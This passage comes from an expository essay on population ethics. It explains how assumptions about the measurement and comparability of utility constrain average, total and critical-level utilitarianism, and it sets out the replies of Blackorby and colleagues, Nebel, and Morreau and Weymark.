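2. Let Cat also exist, at −30, whether or not Bob does. By extended independence, adding Bob at 2 to Ann and Cat leaves the value unchanged.
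3. Ann is unaffected in this comparison, so we can leave her out. Adding Bob at 2 to Cat alone leaves the value unchanged.
4. Any population could take Cat's place, so 2 is the critical level for every population.
5. Now add 3 to every utility. Ann is at 8 and Bob is at 5, and by information invariance, adding Bob still leaves the value unchanged. So 5 is a critical level for a population of one person at 8.
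6. By step 4, the critical level for that population is 2. Strong Pareto does not allow it to have both.

The proof changes only the zero of the scale, so the contradiction would remain even if utility had a natural unit. It also need only assume that some population has a critical level, since extended independence then implies that all the others have the same one.

The ethical conditions are consistent with one another. Blackorby and colleagues prove that critical-level generalized utilitarianism is the only kind of rule that satisfies continuity, anonymity, strong Pareto, extended independence and expansion equivalence. The contradiction arises only when the utility numbers also have an arbitrary zero.

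One could keep both the arbitrary zero and extended independence by giving up expansion equivalence. That would allow the rule that always ranks the larger population higher, or the opposite rule, which counts every additional person as a loss however good their life is. Another option is to use sums for populations of equal size and leave populations of different sizes unranked. In *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) warn that incomplete rankings usually allow money pumps, series of individually acceptable trades that leave the chooser worse off. They add that if changes in population made outcomes incomparable, limiting climate change would not count as better than letting temperatures rise steeply, because different people would exist in the two cases.

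### What the average rule costs

Anyone who gives up extended independence can keep averaging, but must accept that adding a bad life improves an outcome whenever the existing people are even worse off on average. The average rule can also rank adding a bad life above adding good ones. Suppose zero does mark a neutral life and ten people live at 10. Adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding ten people at 5 lowers it to 7.5. Philosophers call this a form of the sadistic conclusion, although the average rule avoids the form that critical-level utilitarianism implies. It never ranks a population in which every life is bad above one in which every life is good, because the first average is negative and the second positive.

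Other rules that don't need a fixed zero have the same problem with bad lives. Suppose a rule satisfies information invariance under full comparability and gives some population a critical level of 20. If everyone in that population were 100 units worse off, the critical level would have to be −80. So when people are badly enough off, the critical level is below neutrality, wherever neutrality lies.

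*Price-Independent Welfare Prescriptions and Population Size* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1997) describes a similar difficulty for rules that rank populations by income. Doubling all prices and all incomes leaves everyone equally well off. If a ranking of incomes must hold at every price level, it must therefore stay the same when every income is multiplied by a common factor, and the critical income changes by the same factor. At given prices, however, a neutral life requires a specific income. Suppose that income is 10 and the average income is 4. Ranking by average income then favours adding a person with an income of 5, whose life is not worth living.

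The average's dependence on unaffected people is a separate problem. Suppose that 100 people live today at utility level 5, that 100 people lived in ancient Egypt, and that a couple could have a child who would live at level 6. The child would lower the overall average if the Egyptians lived at 9, making the average 7, but raise it if they lived at 1, making the average 3. By the average standard, a discovery about ancient Egypt could therefore show that having the child makes the world worse. According to Tarsney and colleagues, Jeff McMahan first raised this objection in 1981 and Parfit added the Egyptian example in 1984.

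The average rule also ranks a single person at 8.1 above ten billion people at 8. The objection to this ranking does not depend on where the neutral level is, but total utilitarianism also ranks a single person above ten billion people at 8 if that person's utility is high enough.

Averaging lifetime utilities avoids a more familiar complaint, that averaging recommends killing people who are less happy than most. As Grill (2023) explains in *The Sum of Averages*, an early death usually makes the person's whole life worse and does not remove them from the population, so it lowers the average.

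### What a defender can say

Grill thinks that averaging expresses what many people believe about the future. The number of future people does not seem to matter much, as long as there are enough for rich and varied lives and humanity continues, but it does matter that they live well. A high average shows that a population is doing well in general, whereas a high total may come from a very large number of lives barely worth living. Defenders can also point out, as Crooked Timber's *Utilitarianism* (2026) does, that policy analysts almost always compare averages when they compare different populations. This practice is weak support for averaging as an ethical principle because, as Tarsney and colleagues note, economists who add up averages for successive periods do so at least partly out of convenience and tradition.

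A defender of average utilitarianism can answer the objection about bad lives by denying that any level of well-being is negative. Gustafsson and Spears (2023), in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*, set out this reply without endorsing it. It is doubtful that people who never exist have any level of well-being, which casts doubt on the natural idea that a neutral life is as good for a person as never existing. Averaging does not require people who never exist to have a level of well-being. The reply fits full comparability exactly, since "a life below neutrality" has no meaning on a scale with an arbitrary zero.

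Blackorby and colleagues, however, define a neutral life as one that is as good as a life without any experiences. Someone who denies that existence can be better or worse than nonexistence can still accept this definition, because it compares two lives. The defender would have to reject this comparison too, and hold that no life, however full of pain, is bad in the relevant sense for the person who lives it.

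The defender can accept the implication about ancient Egypt and say that the well-being of past people is morally relevant. Gustafsson and Spears therefore construct a case in which neither reply helps. Two states of the world are equally likely, and a choice between prospects A and B affects only Bob. Ann exists only in the first state, where her utility is 1 under either prospect.

| | First state | Second state | Expected average |
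|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect A | Ann 1, Bob 1 (average 1) | Bob 7 (average 7) | 4 |
| Prospect B | Ann 1, Bob 9 (average 5) | Bob 1 (average 1) | 3 |

Bob has an even chance of 1 or 7 under A and an even chance of 1 or 9 under B, so B is better for him. But the expected average is higher under A, because his high utility counts for more when he is the only person. The case involves no negative utilities, and its verdict does not depend on where the zero is set or on any difference in how well off the unaffected person is.

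The defender still has possible replies. An egalitarian might prefer A because Ann and Bob are equally well off in the first state. Or one could calculate each person's expected utility across the states in which that person exists, and then average over people. This favours B, by 3 to 2.5, but Gustafsson and Spears show that it can favour a prospect with a lower average in every state. Suppose that under the first prospect, Ann and Bob both have 5 in the first state and Bob alone has 1 in the second. Under the second prospect, Ann alone has 6 in the first state and both have 2 in the second. The first prospect has averages of 5 and 1, and the second has averages of 6 and 2. Yet averaging the individual expectations gives 4 for the first prospect and 3 for the second.

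Grill tries to repair the average rule by averaging lifetime well-being among people born in the same period, such as a year, and then adding up the averages for all periods. Egyptians who died long ago then have no effect on whether a child born today is a good addition. Tarsney and colleagues reply that people born at the same time can be just as irrelevant. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would still have to consider the Egyptians living across the ocean.

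They also show that the repaired rule violates Pareto. Suppose two people with utilities of 31 and 21 are born in the first period and a third, with 11, in the second. The averages are 26 and 11, which sum to 37. If the second person is instead born in the second period and everyone is 1 unit worse off, the averages are 30 and 15, which sum to 45. The rule ranks this outcome higher, although the same people exist and all are worse off.

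Adding the averages also makes the ranking depend on the choice of zero again, so this repair loses the property that made averaging usable on a scale with an arbitrary zero. For example, one period with an average of 5 ranks above two periods with averages of 3 and 1, by 5 to 4. If we add 2 to every utility, the single period ranks below the other two, by 7 to 8.

### A measurement assumption with ethical consequences

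Blackorby and colleagues consider it clearly undesirable for information assumptions to restrict critical levels in this way. How good a new life must be to improve an outcome is an ethical question, whereas full comparability is only an assumption about what utility numbers represent. The proof of the average rule gives no moral reason to require newcomers to live better than the existing average. The requirement follows from allowing the scale to be stretched around any level, combined with conditions that don't involve averages.

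A defender of the average rule could answer that ethics can use only the facts there are. If no fact distinguishes good lives from bad ones, a critical level cannot depend on that distinction, and ignoring it is no flaw in the average rule. This reply is consistent, but it makes the case for averaging depend on there being no neutral level. Anyone who thinks that some lives are good and others bad for the people who live them already accepts a comparison that full comparability leaves out. Blackorby and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this omission and propose to restore the comparison through norms such as a neutral life.

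## How a neutral level supplies the missing information

To apply total utilitarianism to populations of different sizes, we need to know which lives are neutral, and a utility scale with an arbitrary zero doesn't record this. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) propose adding this information by allowing only utility profiles in which a certain kind of life, the norm, has the same number for everyone. If people share a common unit of utility and a neutral life has the number zero for all of them, total utilitarianism can rank any two populations. Critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level above neutrality requires either a second norm or a different norm.

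### Fixing a neutral life at zero

Suppose a neutral life has a utility of 10 on Ann's scale and 2 on Bob's. In some outcome, Ann has a utility of 12 and Bob has 7. Ann's number is higher, but she is only 2 units above neutrality, while Bob is 5 units above it. To satisfy the norm, we can subtract 10 from all of Ann's utilities and 2 from all of Bob's. Ann then has 2, Bob has 5, and a neutral life has 0 on both scales. Unit comparability lets us subtract a different constant for each person because this doesn't change anyone's gains or losses.

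Now try to rewrite the adjusted numbers again. Under unit comparability, each $u_i$ may become $a_i + b\,u_i$, so the number for person $i$'s neutral life changes from 0 to

$$a_i + b \cdot 0 = a_i.$$

The norm requires the new number to be 0 as well, so $a_i = 0$. The same goes for every other person, and the only rewritings left are

$$b\,u_i,$$

with the same positive $b$ for everyone. This is ratio-scale comparability.

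Ratio-scale comparability allows all comparisons of utility levels between people, while unit comparability allows none. The extra information comes from the norm, which Blackorby and colleagues say permits comparisons between people at a single utility level. Adopting it means accepting that a neutral life is exactly as good for Ann as for Bob. The common unit then extends the comparison to all other levels. If Ann is 2 units above neutrality and Bob is 5 units above it, Bob is 3 units better off than Ann.

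Starting from full comparability gives the same result, since $a + b \cdot 0 = 0$ also requires $a = 0$, but the norm could then conflict with facts about levels. If Ann's neutral life were better than Bob's, no common constant could set both neutral lives to zero. This conflict cannot arise under unit comparability because there are no such facts.

The norm has to restrict the admissible profiles because a welfarist rule ranks two outcomes using only the utilities in those outcomes. The lists (5, 5) and (3, 3, 3) don't show which number a neutral life has. If every profile is admissible, the lists occur in some profiles where a neutral life is at 0 and in others where it is at −3. Measured from neutrality, the two people have the greater total in the first case (10 to 9), and the three people have the greater total in the second (18 to 16). But the rule must rank the lists the same way in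 both cases. Blackorby and colleagues conclude that the standard framework, which admits every profile, is inadequate to define norms. If a neutral life is at 0 in every admissible profile, the lists alone determine which total is greater.

### Total utilitarianism with a fixed zero

Let one outcome contain $n$ people with utilities $u_i$ and another contain $m$ people with utilities $v_j$. Changing the unit changes the difference between their totals to

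$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} b\,u_i - \sum_{j=1}^{m} b\,v_j = b\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i - \sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j\right).$$

Since $b$ is positive, the difference keeps its sign, whatever $n$ and $m$ are. For example, two people at 5 have a total of 10, and three people at 3 have a total of 9. In a unit a quarter as large, the totals are 40 and 36, so the first is still greater. The norm rules out the changes that reversed rankings before, because adding 2 to every utility would put a neutral life at 2 instead of 0, and adding 4 to Bob's utilities alone would put his neutral life at 4.

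Setting the neutral level at zero also makes the switching level, at which two populations have equal totals, easier to use. The larger population then has the greater total exactly when the switching level is positive. In the example, the switching level is −1, so the smaller population has the greater total. Changing the unit multiplies the switching level by $b$ and cannot change its sign.

*Better than nothing*, a paper on what makes a life good or bad overall, also points out that totals can be compared across population sizes only on a ratio scale, and that a common way to get one is to set zero at a neutral life.

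A neutral norm is not enough if each person's utility has its own arbitrary unit. Utilities could then still be rewritten as $b_i\,u_i$, with a separate positive $b_i$ for each person. Suppose Ann alone exists at 5 in one outcome and Bob alone exists at 3 in another. Doubling Bob's utilities leaves his neutral life at zero but raises his 3 to 6, so the outcome with Bob now has the greater total. We would know that both lives are good, but not which is better. Anonymity and Pareto lead to the same contradiction as when Bob's zero was arbitrary.

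With a common unit, a fixed zero also allows some rules that unit comparability excludes even for a fixed population, such as adding the square roots of utilities. In our earlier example, this rule ranked Ann at 4 and Bob at 9 equal to Ann at 1 and Bob at 16, but adding 5 to Ann's utilities broke the tie. That addition is not allowed under the neutral norm, and doubling every utility preserves the tie, at about 7.07 on each side.

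For three or more people in a fixed population, Blackorby and Bossert identify every rule that satisfies continuity, anonymity, strong Pareto, same-number independence and information invariance under ratio-scale comparability. Each rule converts a utility $u$ to $u^r$ if it is at or above zero and to $-\beta(-u)^r$ if it is below zero, then adds the results. Both $r$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. Utilitarianism sets both to 1. If $r$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 2, utilities below zero, the neutral level, count double.

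Oddly, the rule with $r = 1/2$ and $\beta = 1$ favours equality among people above neutrality but inequality among people below it. Two people at −4 have a total score of −4, while one person at 0 and another at −8 have a total of about −2.83, so the rule ranks the unequal outcome higher. Nebel proves that if utilities can be positive or negative, no choice of constants gives a rule on the list that always favours transfers that narrow the gap between a better-off and a worse-off person.

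### Why a positive critical level needs more

Under ratio-scale comparability, a nonzero critical level changes meaning when the unit changes. In Nebel's example, Ann exists alone at 10, and the question is whether adding Bob at 1 makes the outcome better. For any critical level between 1 and 10, critical-level utilitarianism implies that it does not, but multiplying both people's utilities by ten reverses the verdict. With a critical level of 5, the scores are as follows.

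| Utilities | Ann alone | Ann and Bob | Effect of adding Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann 10, Bob 1 | 5 | 1 | −4 |
| Ann 100, Bob 10 | 95 | 100 | +5 |

Under ratio-scale comparability, both rows may describe the same two lives in different units, so information invariance requires the same answer for both. In general, if changing the unit multiplies utilities by $b$, a person's contribution changes from $u - \alpha$ to $b\,u - \alpha$. For a positive $u$, these have opposite signs whenever $\alpha$ lies between $u$ and $b\,u$.

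The problem affects every rule with a fixed critical level above neutrality. Strong Pareto and extended independence imply that if any population has a critical level, all populations share the same one, $c$. Doubling every utility turns a life at $c$ into a life at $2c$, so by information invariance $2c$ must also be a critical level. Strong Pareto does not allow two critical levels for one population, so $2c = c$, and $c$ must be zero. Since zero represents a neutral life, the critical level must be the neutral level.

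This has a serious ethical consequence. If the critical level is the neutral level, adding any life worth living is an improvement, as the Pareto plus principle requires. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, prove that Pareto plus leads to the repugnant conclusion for any rule that ranks populations of equal size by sums of utilities, or of transformed utilities. An example with plain sums shows how the proof works:

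1. Start with ten people at 100 and add 5,000 people at 0.1. By Pareto plus, this is an improvement.
2. The 5,010 people now have a total of 1,500. If they all lived at 0.3 instead, their total would be 1,503. The population is the same size, so this is a further improvement.
3. Hence 5,010 people at 0.3 are better than ten people at 100.

The same steps work for any higher starting level and any lower final level above zero, if enough people are added.

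Here again, a measurement assumption limits which ethical rules are possible. A neutral norm and a common unit remove the impossibility that arose under full comparability, but only for rules whose critical level equals the neutral level. Blackorby and colleagues recommend a critical level above neutrality, which requires more information.

One could instead give up extended independence and let the critical level vary with the population. Average utilitarianism passes the test because its critical level is the existing average, which scales by the same factor as everyone's utility. It is an exception to Nebel's claim in *Ethics without numbers* that a ratio scale rules out theories on which adding lives barely worth living is bad. The claim holds for theories with a fixed critical level, but under average utilitarianism, adding such lives to a well-off population is bad on any ratio scale.

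Nebel's own answer to the tenfold example is that a critical level is an amount of well-being, not a bare number. If Ann is at 10 units, Bob is at 1 and the critical level is at 5, using a unit one-tenth as large changes these numbers to 100, 10 and 50. Adding Bob then contributes −40 new units, the same loss as −4 old units. Multiplying only Ann's and Bob's utilities by ten, while keeping the critical level at 5, would describe a different case, in which both are really ten times better off. Bob would then be above the critical level, so it would be no surprise if adding him were good.

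This answer keeps the ranking stable, but someone still has to specify how much well-being the critical level represents. "Five units above neutrality" specifies an amount only if people know how large a unit is. One way to set the unit is to choose a particular kind of life and assign it a number.

### Adding an excellent life

For the second norm, Blackorby and colleagues choose a satisfactory or excellent life and assign it the number one for everyone. The choice need not have anything to do with the critical level. It only has to be above neutrality. With both norms in place, the utilities can start out with much less information than unit comparability provides. It is enough for each person's gains and losses to be comparable with that person's own other gains and losses. Economists call such utilities cardinally measurable. Each $u_i$ may then become

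$$a_i + b_i\,u_i,$$

where both the constant $a_i$ and the positive factor $b_i$ may differ from person to person. Blackorby and colleagues prove that the two norms leave no freedom to rewrite the numbers:

1. A neutral life has the number 0 before the rewriting and $a_i + b_i \cdot 0 = a_i$ after it. The norm requires 0 again, so $a_i = 0$.
2. An excellent life has the number 1 before the rewriting and $a_i + b_i \cdot 1 = b_i$ after it, since $a_i = 0$. The norm requires 1 again, so $b_i = 1$.
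3. The only permitted rewriting therefore turns $u_i$ into $0 + 1 \cdot u_i$, which is $u_i$.

Information invariance now rules out nothing. All comparisons of levels, differences and ratios are meaningful, and so are the numbers themselves.

To apply the norms to utilities on any cardinal scale, measure how far a life lies along the way from the person's neutral life to that person's excellent life:

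$$\frac{\text{utility} - \text{neutral}}{\text{excellent} - \text{neutral}}.$$

| | Neutral life | Excellent life | Utility in x | Utility under both norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 60 | 35 | 0.5 |
| Bob | −2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |

If we double Ann's original numbers and add 3, her neutral life moves to 23, her excellent life to 123 and her utility in x to 73. The result is still 0.5, because 73 is halfway between 23 and 123. Bob is better off than Ann in x, whatever scales their utilities started on.

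Critical-level utilitarianism can now use any number as its critical level. A critical level of 0.2 stands for a life one-fifth of the way from neutral to excellent. In the tenfold example, if an excellent life was originally at 20, then under both norms Ann is at 0.5, Bob is at 0.05 and the critical level of 5 is at 0.25. Adding Bob therefore contributes 0.05 − 0.25 = −0.2. All of these numbers stay the same if the original unit changes.

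The choice of excellent life affects the numbers. If we chose a life twice as far above neutrality, every utility would be halved, and we would have to restate a critical level of 0.2 as 0.1. The ranking would stay the same, provided that the new life is twice as far above neutrality for everyone. If the distance doubled for Ann and tripled for Bob, Bob's well-being would count for less relative to Ann's than before.

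The main drawback of deriving comparability from norms is that it assigns the number one to the step from neutral to excellent for both Ann and Bob, although cardinal utilities alone give no reason to treat these steps as equal. Peitler and Schlag's method uses the same algebra, giving each person's worst alternative 0 and best alternative 1, but those anchors depend on which alternatives are available. Norms refer to kinds of life, so adding an option does not change them.

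Someone who already accepts a common unit has less freedom in choosing the second norm. If Ann's excellent life is 50 common units above neutrality and Bob's is 40, no permitted rewriting gives both lives the number one. The norm must therefore be a kind of life that is equally far above neutrality for everybody. It then only fixes the size of the unit, since the common unit already makes gains and losses comparable between people.

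Recent work in population ethics still relies on information of this kind. In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) set the utility of a neutral life to zero and assume that utility levels are numerically significant. A fixed zero alone would not justify this assumption, but their rules also need a meaningful unit because they use fixed critical levels, or intervals of them, that may differ from zero. Nebel questions whether imposing norms differs from assuming a more informative scale, but the algebra is the same either way.

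### Putting zero at the critical level

Critical-level utilitarianism can manage with one norm if the norm is a life at the critical level instead of a neutral life. Give such a life the number zero for everyone. Under unit comparability, the constants $a_i$ must again be zero, by the same argument as before, and only $b\,u_i$ is left. Each person's utility is now the distance from the critical level, so critical-level utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the plain sum

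$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i,$$

which keeps its ranking under any change of unit. In Nebel's example with a critical level of 5, Ann's 10 becomes 5 and Bob's 1 becomes −4. Multiplying by ten gives 50 and −40, and adding Bob is bad in both cases.

Critical-level utilitarianism can rank populations without a neutral level, because it needs only a fixed critical level. Total utilitarianism needs the neutral level because it uses that level as its critical level.

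Peter Hammond and Partha Dasgupta use this convention, which can make rules hard to recognize. In *Consequentialist demographic norms and parenting rights* (1988), Hammond derives a rule from conditions that include the ethical irrelevance of distant ancestors. He calls it classical utilitarianism, which is usually another name for total utilitarianism. But if zero is a critical level above neutrality, adding up utilities gives what Blackorby and colleagues call critical-level utilitarianism.

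Negative numbers also take on a different meaning when utilities are measured from the critical level. Blackorby and colleagues give an example with a critical level of 2, in which two people have utilities of 4 and 1, measured from neutrality. Measured from the critical level, they have 2 and −1, for a total of 1. Cutting the second person's life short, so that it is only neutral as a whole, would lower that person's number to −2 and the total to 0. This would be worse, even though the total would have been 2, a better outcome, if the second person had never existed. The −1 means that adding this life made the outcome worse, not that the life is bad for the person living it or that ending it early would be an improvement.

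We need to know where neutrality lies to tell whether a life is good for the person living it, and to answer some of the main questions about the rule itself. According to Blackorby and colleagues, using a different zero requires adjusting the definitions of the principles. For example, the repugnant conclusion concerns lives slightly above neutrality, which on this scale are not lives slightly above zero.

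With the critical level at zero, ranking by sums places two billion people at 0.1 above one million people at 100. If a neutral life is also at zero, the larger population consists of people whose lives are barely worth living, and the ranking is an instance of the repugnant conclusion. If a neutral life is instead at −20, the sums and the ranking are unchanged, but those people are 20.1 units above neutrality, and the ranking is much easier to accept.

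Where a neutral life falls on this scale also determines whether the rule satisfies Pareto plus and the negative expansion principle. Under the latter, adding a person whose life is below neutrality, without affecting anyone else, always makes an outcome worse.

| Neutral life, with the critical level at zero | Pareto plus | Negative expansion principle | Repugnant conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below zero | Violated | Satisfied | Avoided |
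| At zero | Satisfied | Satisfied | Implied |
| Above zero | Satisfied | Violated | Implied |

In the top row, some good lives have negative numbers, so adding them makes the outcome worse, while in the bottom row some bad lives have positive numbers, so adding them makes it better. Two people could therefore agree on the ranking of every pair of populations but disagree about whether the rule ranks adding bad lives as an improvement.

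Setting zero at neutrality is also practical, because it lets people with different ethical views agree on the numbers they assign to lives. Whether a life is neutral depends on how good it is for the person living it. People can then disagree openly about the critical level, which depends on an ethical judgement about population. If everyone instead set zero at their preferred critical level, people with different ethical views would assign different numbers to the same life. Average utilitarians could not use that convention, because their critical level changes with the population.

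The following table shows which rules pass the test under each combination of assumptions. It lists only the main rules that satisfy anonymity and weak Pareto.

| Information assumed | Rewritings left | Population principles that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Unit comparability, no norm | $a_i + b\,u_i$ | None |
| Full comparability, no norm | $a + b\,u_i$ | Average utilitarianism and maximin; not total or critical-level utilitarianism |
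| Cardinal utilities, neutral life at 0 | $b_i\,u_i$ | None |
| Unit or full comparability, neutral life at 0 | $b\,u_i$ | Total and average utilitarianism; critical-level utilitarianism only if the critical level is neutral |
| Unit comparability, life at the critical level at 0 | $b\,u_i$ | Critical-level utilitarianism with that critical level; average utilitarianism |
| Cardinal utilities, neutral life at 0 and excellent life at 1 | $u_i$ | All, including critical-level utilitarianism with any critical level |

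## Does the argument show that well-being needs a richer scale?

The results so far all depend on information invariance. Critics of this condition agree that a change of scale should not affect which population is better, but they deny that the formal condition expresses this idea correctly. If they are right, a rule with a fixed critical level can rank populations of different sizes even if well-being has no zero of its own, because the rule itself can specify that level.

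### The argument in four steps

1. Utilities represent only certain facts about well-being. Under full comparability, these are comparisons of levels and differences, and zero is arbitrary.
2. If two utility profiles represent the same facts, a rule must rank the outcomes the same way for both.
3. Total and critical-level utilitarianism rank some outcomes differently for two such profiles.
4. So these rules need utilities that represent more facts, such as which lives are neutral.

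Step 3 is arithmetic, as the example of two people at 5 and three at 3 showed. Step 1 is an assumption about well-being, and Blackorby and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing more facts about well-being than step 1 does. The critics dispute step 2.

Step 2 is information invariance, which the legal scholar Matthew Adler calls the Fundamental Principle of Invariance. It is appealing because, as Nebel explains in *Utils and Shmutils*, we should not have to find the one correct unit of well-being before we can tell which outcome is better.

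### Doubled well-being or a halved unit

Sen noticed in 1977 that the formal condition covers more than changes of unit. If everyone's utility number doubles, the unit may have become half as large, or everyone may really be twice as well off. The numbers are the same in both cases, so under the condition the ranking must stay the same either way. Sen found this reasonable for a change of unit but very restrictive for a real improvement in people's lives.

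Morreau and Weymark illustrate the point with a rule that sets a minimum acceptable level of well-being at 25 on the original scale. If everyone reaches this level in both outcomes, the rule ranks the outcomes by total utility. Otherwise, it favours the outcome whose worst-off person fares better.

| | Utilities in x | Utilities in y | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original lives, original unit | 40, 70 | 50, 50 | x |
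| Everyone half as well off, original unit | 20, 35 | 25, 25 | y |
| Everyone half as well off, unit half as large | 40, 70 | 50, 50 | y |

Halving everyone's well-being puts one person in x below the minimum, so y becomes better. Halving the unit then restores the original numbers, but y remains better because nobody's life has changed. The top and bottom rows therefore have the same numbers but opposite rankings. The standard framework does not allow this because it requires the numbers alone to determine the ranking. Morreau and Weymark attribute the conflict to combining that requirement with information invariance.

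One proposal is to attach a scale to every utility profile, including an interpretation of what the numbers mean. A minimum of 25 on one scale can then be 50 on another, just as a life expectancy of 25 years is 50 half-years. Information invariance applies only when the numbers and their interpretation change together. It doesn't constrain which ranking we choose on one scale, but that choice determines the ranking on every other scale.

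Morreau and Weymark work with a fixed population but consider the extension to variable populations straightforward. Suppose a neutral life is at 0 on one scale and at 2 on another. One population has two people at 5 on the first scale, and another has three people at 3. On the second scale, these levels are 7 and 5. Total utilitarianism adds the numbers directly on the first scale, and subtracts 2 from each before adding them on the second. The totals are 10 and 9 on both scales. There is no need to exclude profiles in which a neutral life has a number other than zero, because the scale attached to each profile shows what that number is.

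It is less clear what could supply the interpretation. Morreau and Weymark compare utilities to grades, and a teacher can explain in a rubric what work deserves an A. They acknowledge that there is no consensus about the nature of well-being and assume only that we have adopted some interpretation. Nebel doubts that the comparison carries over to well-being, and also objects that the proposal uses a different rule for each scale, although the aim was to find one rule that gives the same ranking on all of them.

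### A critical level is a quality of life

Nebel traces the problem to the assumption that levels of well-being are numbers. A mass of 5 kilograms is not a number. If masses and lengths were numbers, 5 kilograms would have to be greater than, less than or equal to 4 metres, which makes no sense. Likewise, a person's well-being is not greater than, less than or equal to their height. Numbers describe well-being only relative to a scale, so a rule should compare the levels of well-being themselves.

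On this view, a critical level is also a level of well-being, namely how good a certain kind of life is. When we change the scale, we therefore have to convert the critical level along with every other level. Nebel gave this answer to the tenfold example, which changed the unit, and it also works when the zero is arbitrary. Suppose again that the critical level is 2 on the original scale.

| | Two people | Three people | Critical level | Scores |
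|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3 | 2 | 6 and 3 |
| Same lives, 10 added to each number | 15, 15 | 13, 13, 13 | 12 | 6 and 3 |
| Same lives, numbers doubled and 10 added | 20, 20 | 16, 16, 16 | 14 | 12 and 6 |
| Everyone really 10 units better off, original scale | 15, 15 | 13, 13, 13 | 2 | 26 and 33 |

The first three rows describe the same lives, and the two people rank higher each time. In general, rewriting each $u_i$ as $a + b\,u_i$ also turns the critical level $\alpha$ into $a + b\,\alpha$, and the constant $a$ cancels however many people there are:

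$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[(a + b\,u_i) - (a + b\,\alpha)\bigr] = b\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i - \alpha).$$

In the last row, everyone is much better off, and the three people now rank higher. The new ranking is sensible because their well-being has really changed, with each of them now 11 units above the critical level instead of 1.

Step 2 therefore combines two requirements. The weaker one, which is hard to deny, is that a rule must give the same ranking when we describe the same lives on a different scale. The theorems need a stronger one, that a rule must rank (15, 15) against (13, 13, 13) in the same way as (5, 5) against (3, 3, 3), whether the larger numbers describe the same lives or better ones. The stronger requirement follows from the weaker one only if the rule uses nothing but the numbers. A rule that specifies its critical level as a quality of life satisfies the weaker requirement but violates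 the stronger one.

### Constants in physical laws

Physical laws contain constants that play the same role. In a hypothetical example from Nebel, trees start at a height of 1 metre and double in height every year. Ann fells one tree after a year and another after two years, at an average height of 3 metres. Bob fells both of his after a year and nine months, at about 3.4 metres, so his are taller on average. Multiplying all the growing times by twelve reverses the comparison, because Ann's average becomes about 8.4 million metres and Bob's about 2.1 million.

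Converting years to months also multiplies every number by twelve, but of course it does not change which trees are taller. The law of growth is

$$h(t) = h(0)\cdot 2^{\,t/(1\text{ year})},$$

and in months the constant in the exponent becomes 12 months. Leaving out the constant and putting bare numbers in the exponent would make the result depend on the unit. If we then insisted that multiplying all the times by twelve must never affect the comparison, we would have to conclude that nothing can double every year.

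The constant does not show that time has a natural unit. We could describe the same growth by how long a tree takes to triple in height, and nothing about time itself makes either duration special. Nebel concludes that the law of growth singles out the constant, and that an ethical principle could single out a level of well-being in the same way. Physicists likewise accept a gravitational constant because the law of gravitation requires one. Nebel admits that no ethical principle is as certain as a physical law, but thinks it would be unreasonable to reject an otherwise attractive principle merely because it needs a constant.

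Specifying a level does not require a fixed zero or even comparable differences. Someone who wants to boil water cares whether it reaches 100°C, although zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary. The Mohs scale only orders minerals by hardness, but a collector can refuse all minerals below a certain level.

### Ranking populations without ratios of well-being

In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel develops these ideas into a framework that replaces utility numbers with the levels of well-being they represent. Assumptions about comparability become assumptions about how these levels are related. The counterpart of full comparability is a structure in which we can compare intervals between levels, such as the step from a poor life to a decent one and the step from a decent life to an excellent one. We can also join intervals end to end, so it is meaningful to say that one interval is twice as large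 as another.

Levels themselves cannot be added in this structure. They are like points on a line without an origin, where we can add the distances between points but not the points. Total well-being is therefore undefined. Nebel shows that we can still rank populations of different sizes, by choosing a special level $\theta$ and adding up people's distances from it. The resulting rule, Generalized Interval Utilitarianism, may first apply an increasing transformation $g$ to the levels. In numbers, it ranks outcomes by

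$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[g(u_i) - g(\theta)\bigr].$$

If $g$ leaves every level where it is, this is critical-level utilitarianism with $\theta$ as the critical level. Nebel also gives an example in which $g$ halves distances above $\theta$ and doubles distances below it, which gives more weight to people below $\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is at 2. A person at 6 contributes 2, and a person at 0 contributes −4. If we double all the numbers and add 10, $\theta$ is at 14 and these people are at 22 and 10. They now contribute 4 and −8. Every contribution has doubled, so the ranking stays the same.

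With a continuous $g$, the rule satisfies all the ethical conditions, including extended independence, that no rule can satisfy together under full comparability. It uses only comparisons of levels and differences, and the theorem does not rule it out because it violates the formal invariance condition. Nebel sees it as an advantage that the framework allows more plausible rules than average utilitarianism without assuming a ratio scale.

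The approach can also work when people's levels can't be compared. Nebel considers rules that assign each person a separate special level, though only for a fixed population. Suppose, in the earlier case of Ann alone at 5 and Bob alone at 3, that Ann's special level is 1 and Bob's is 0. Ann is then 4 units above her level, and Bob is 3 units above his. Adding 4 to Bob's utilities also raises his special level to 4, so he is still 3 units above it and Ann's outcome still ranks higher. This avoids the earlier contradiction because the rule does not treat equal numbers as equal well-being. But the rule must specify a level for everyone who might ever exist.

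### Is an anchored scale a ratio scale?

Blackorby and colleagues anchor the scale by admitting only profiles in which a neutral life has the number zero. Nebel asks how this differs from assuming a richer scale, and what justifies requiring this particular norm. If it is a fact that neutral lives are equally good for everyone and neither good nor bad for anyone, the norm records information missing from the original scale. Otherwise, the norm is only a convention about numbers, which cannot make one population better than another.

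Other conventions are just as easy to adopt. In the valley example, plan B's six people at 5 have a greater total than plan A's three people at 8, by 30 to 24. If we instead assign zero to an excellent life, previously at 20, plan B's six people are each at −15, for a total of −90, and plan A's three are each at −12, for a total of −36. Plan A now ranks higher. Blackorby and colleagues can reply that assigning zero to neutral lives is not arbitrary, because total utilitarianism adds up how far lives are above or below neutrality. This is a good reason for their convention, but it comes from the ethical principle, not from the formal restriction on profiles.

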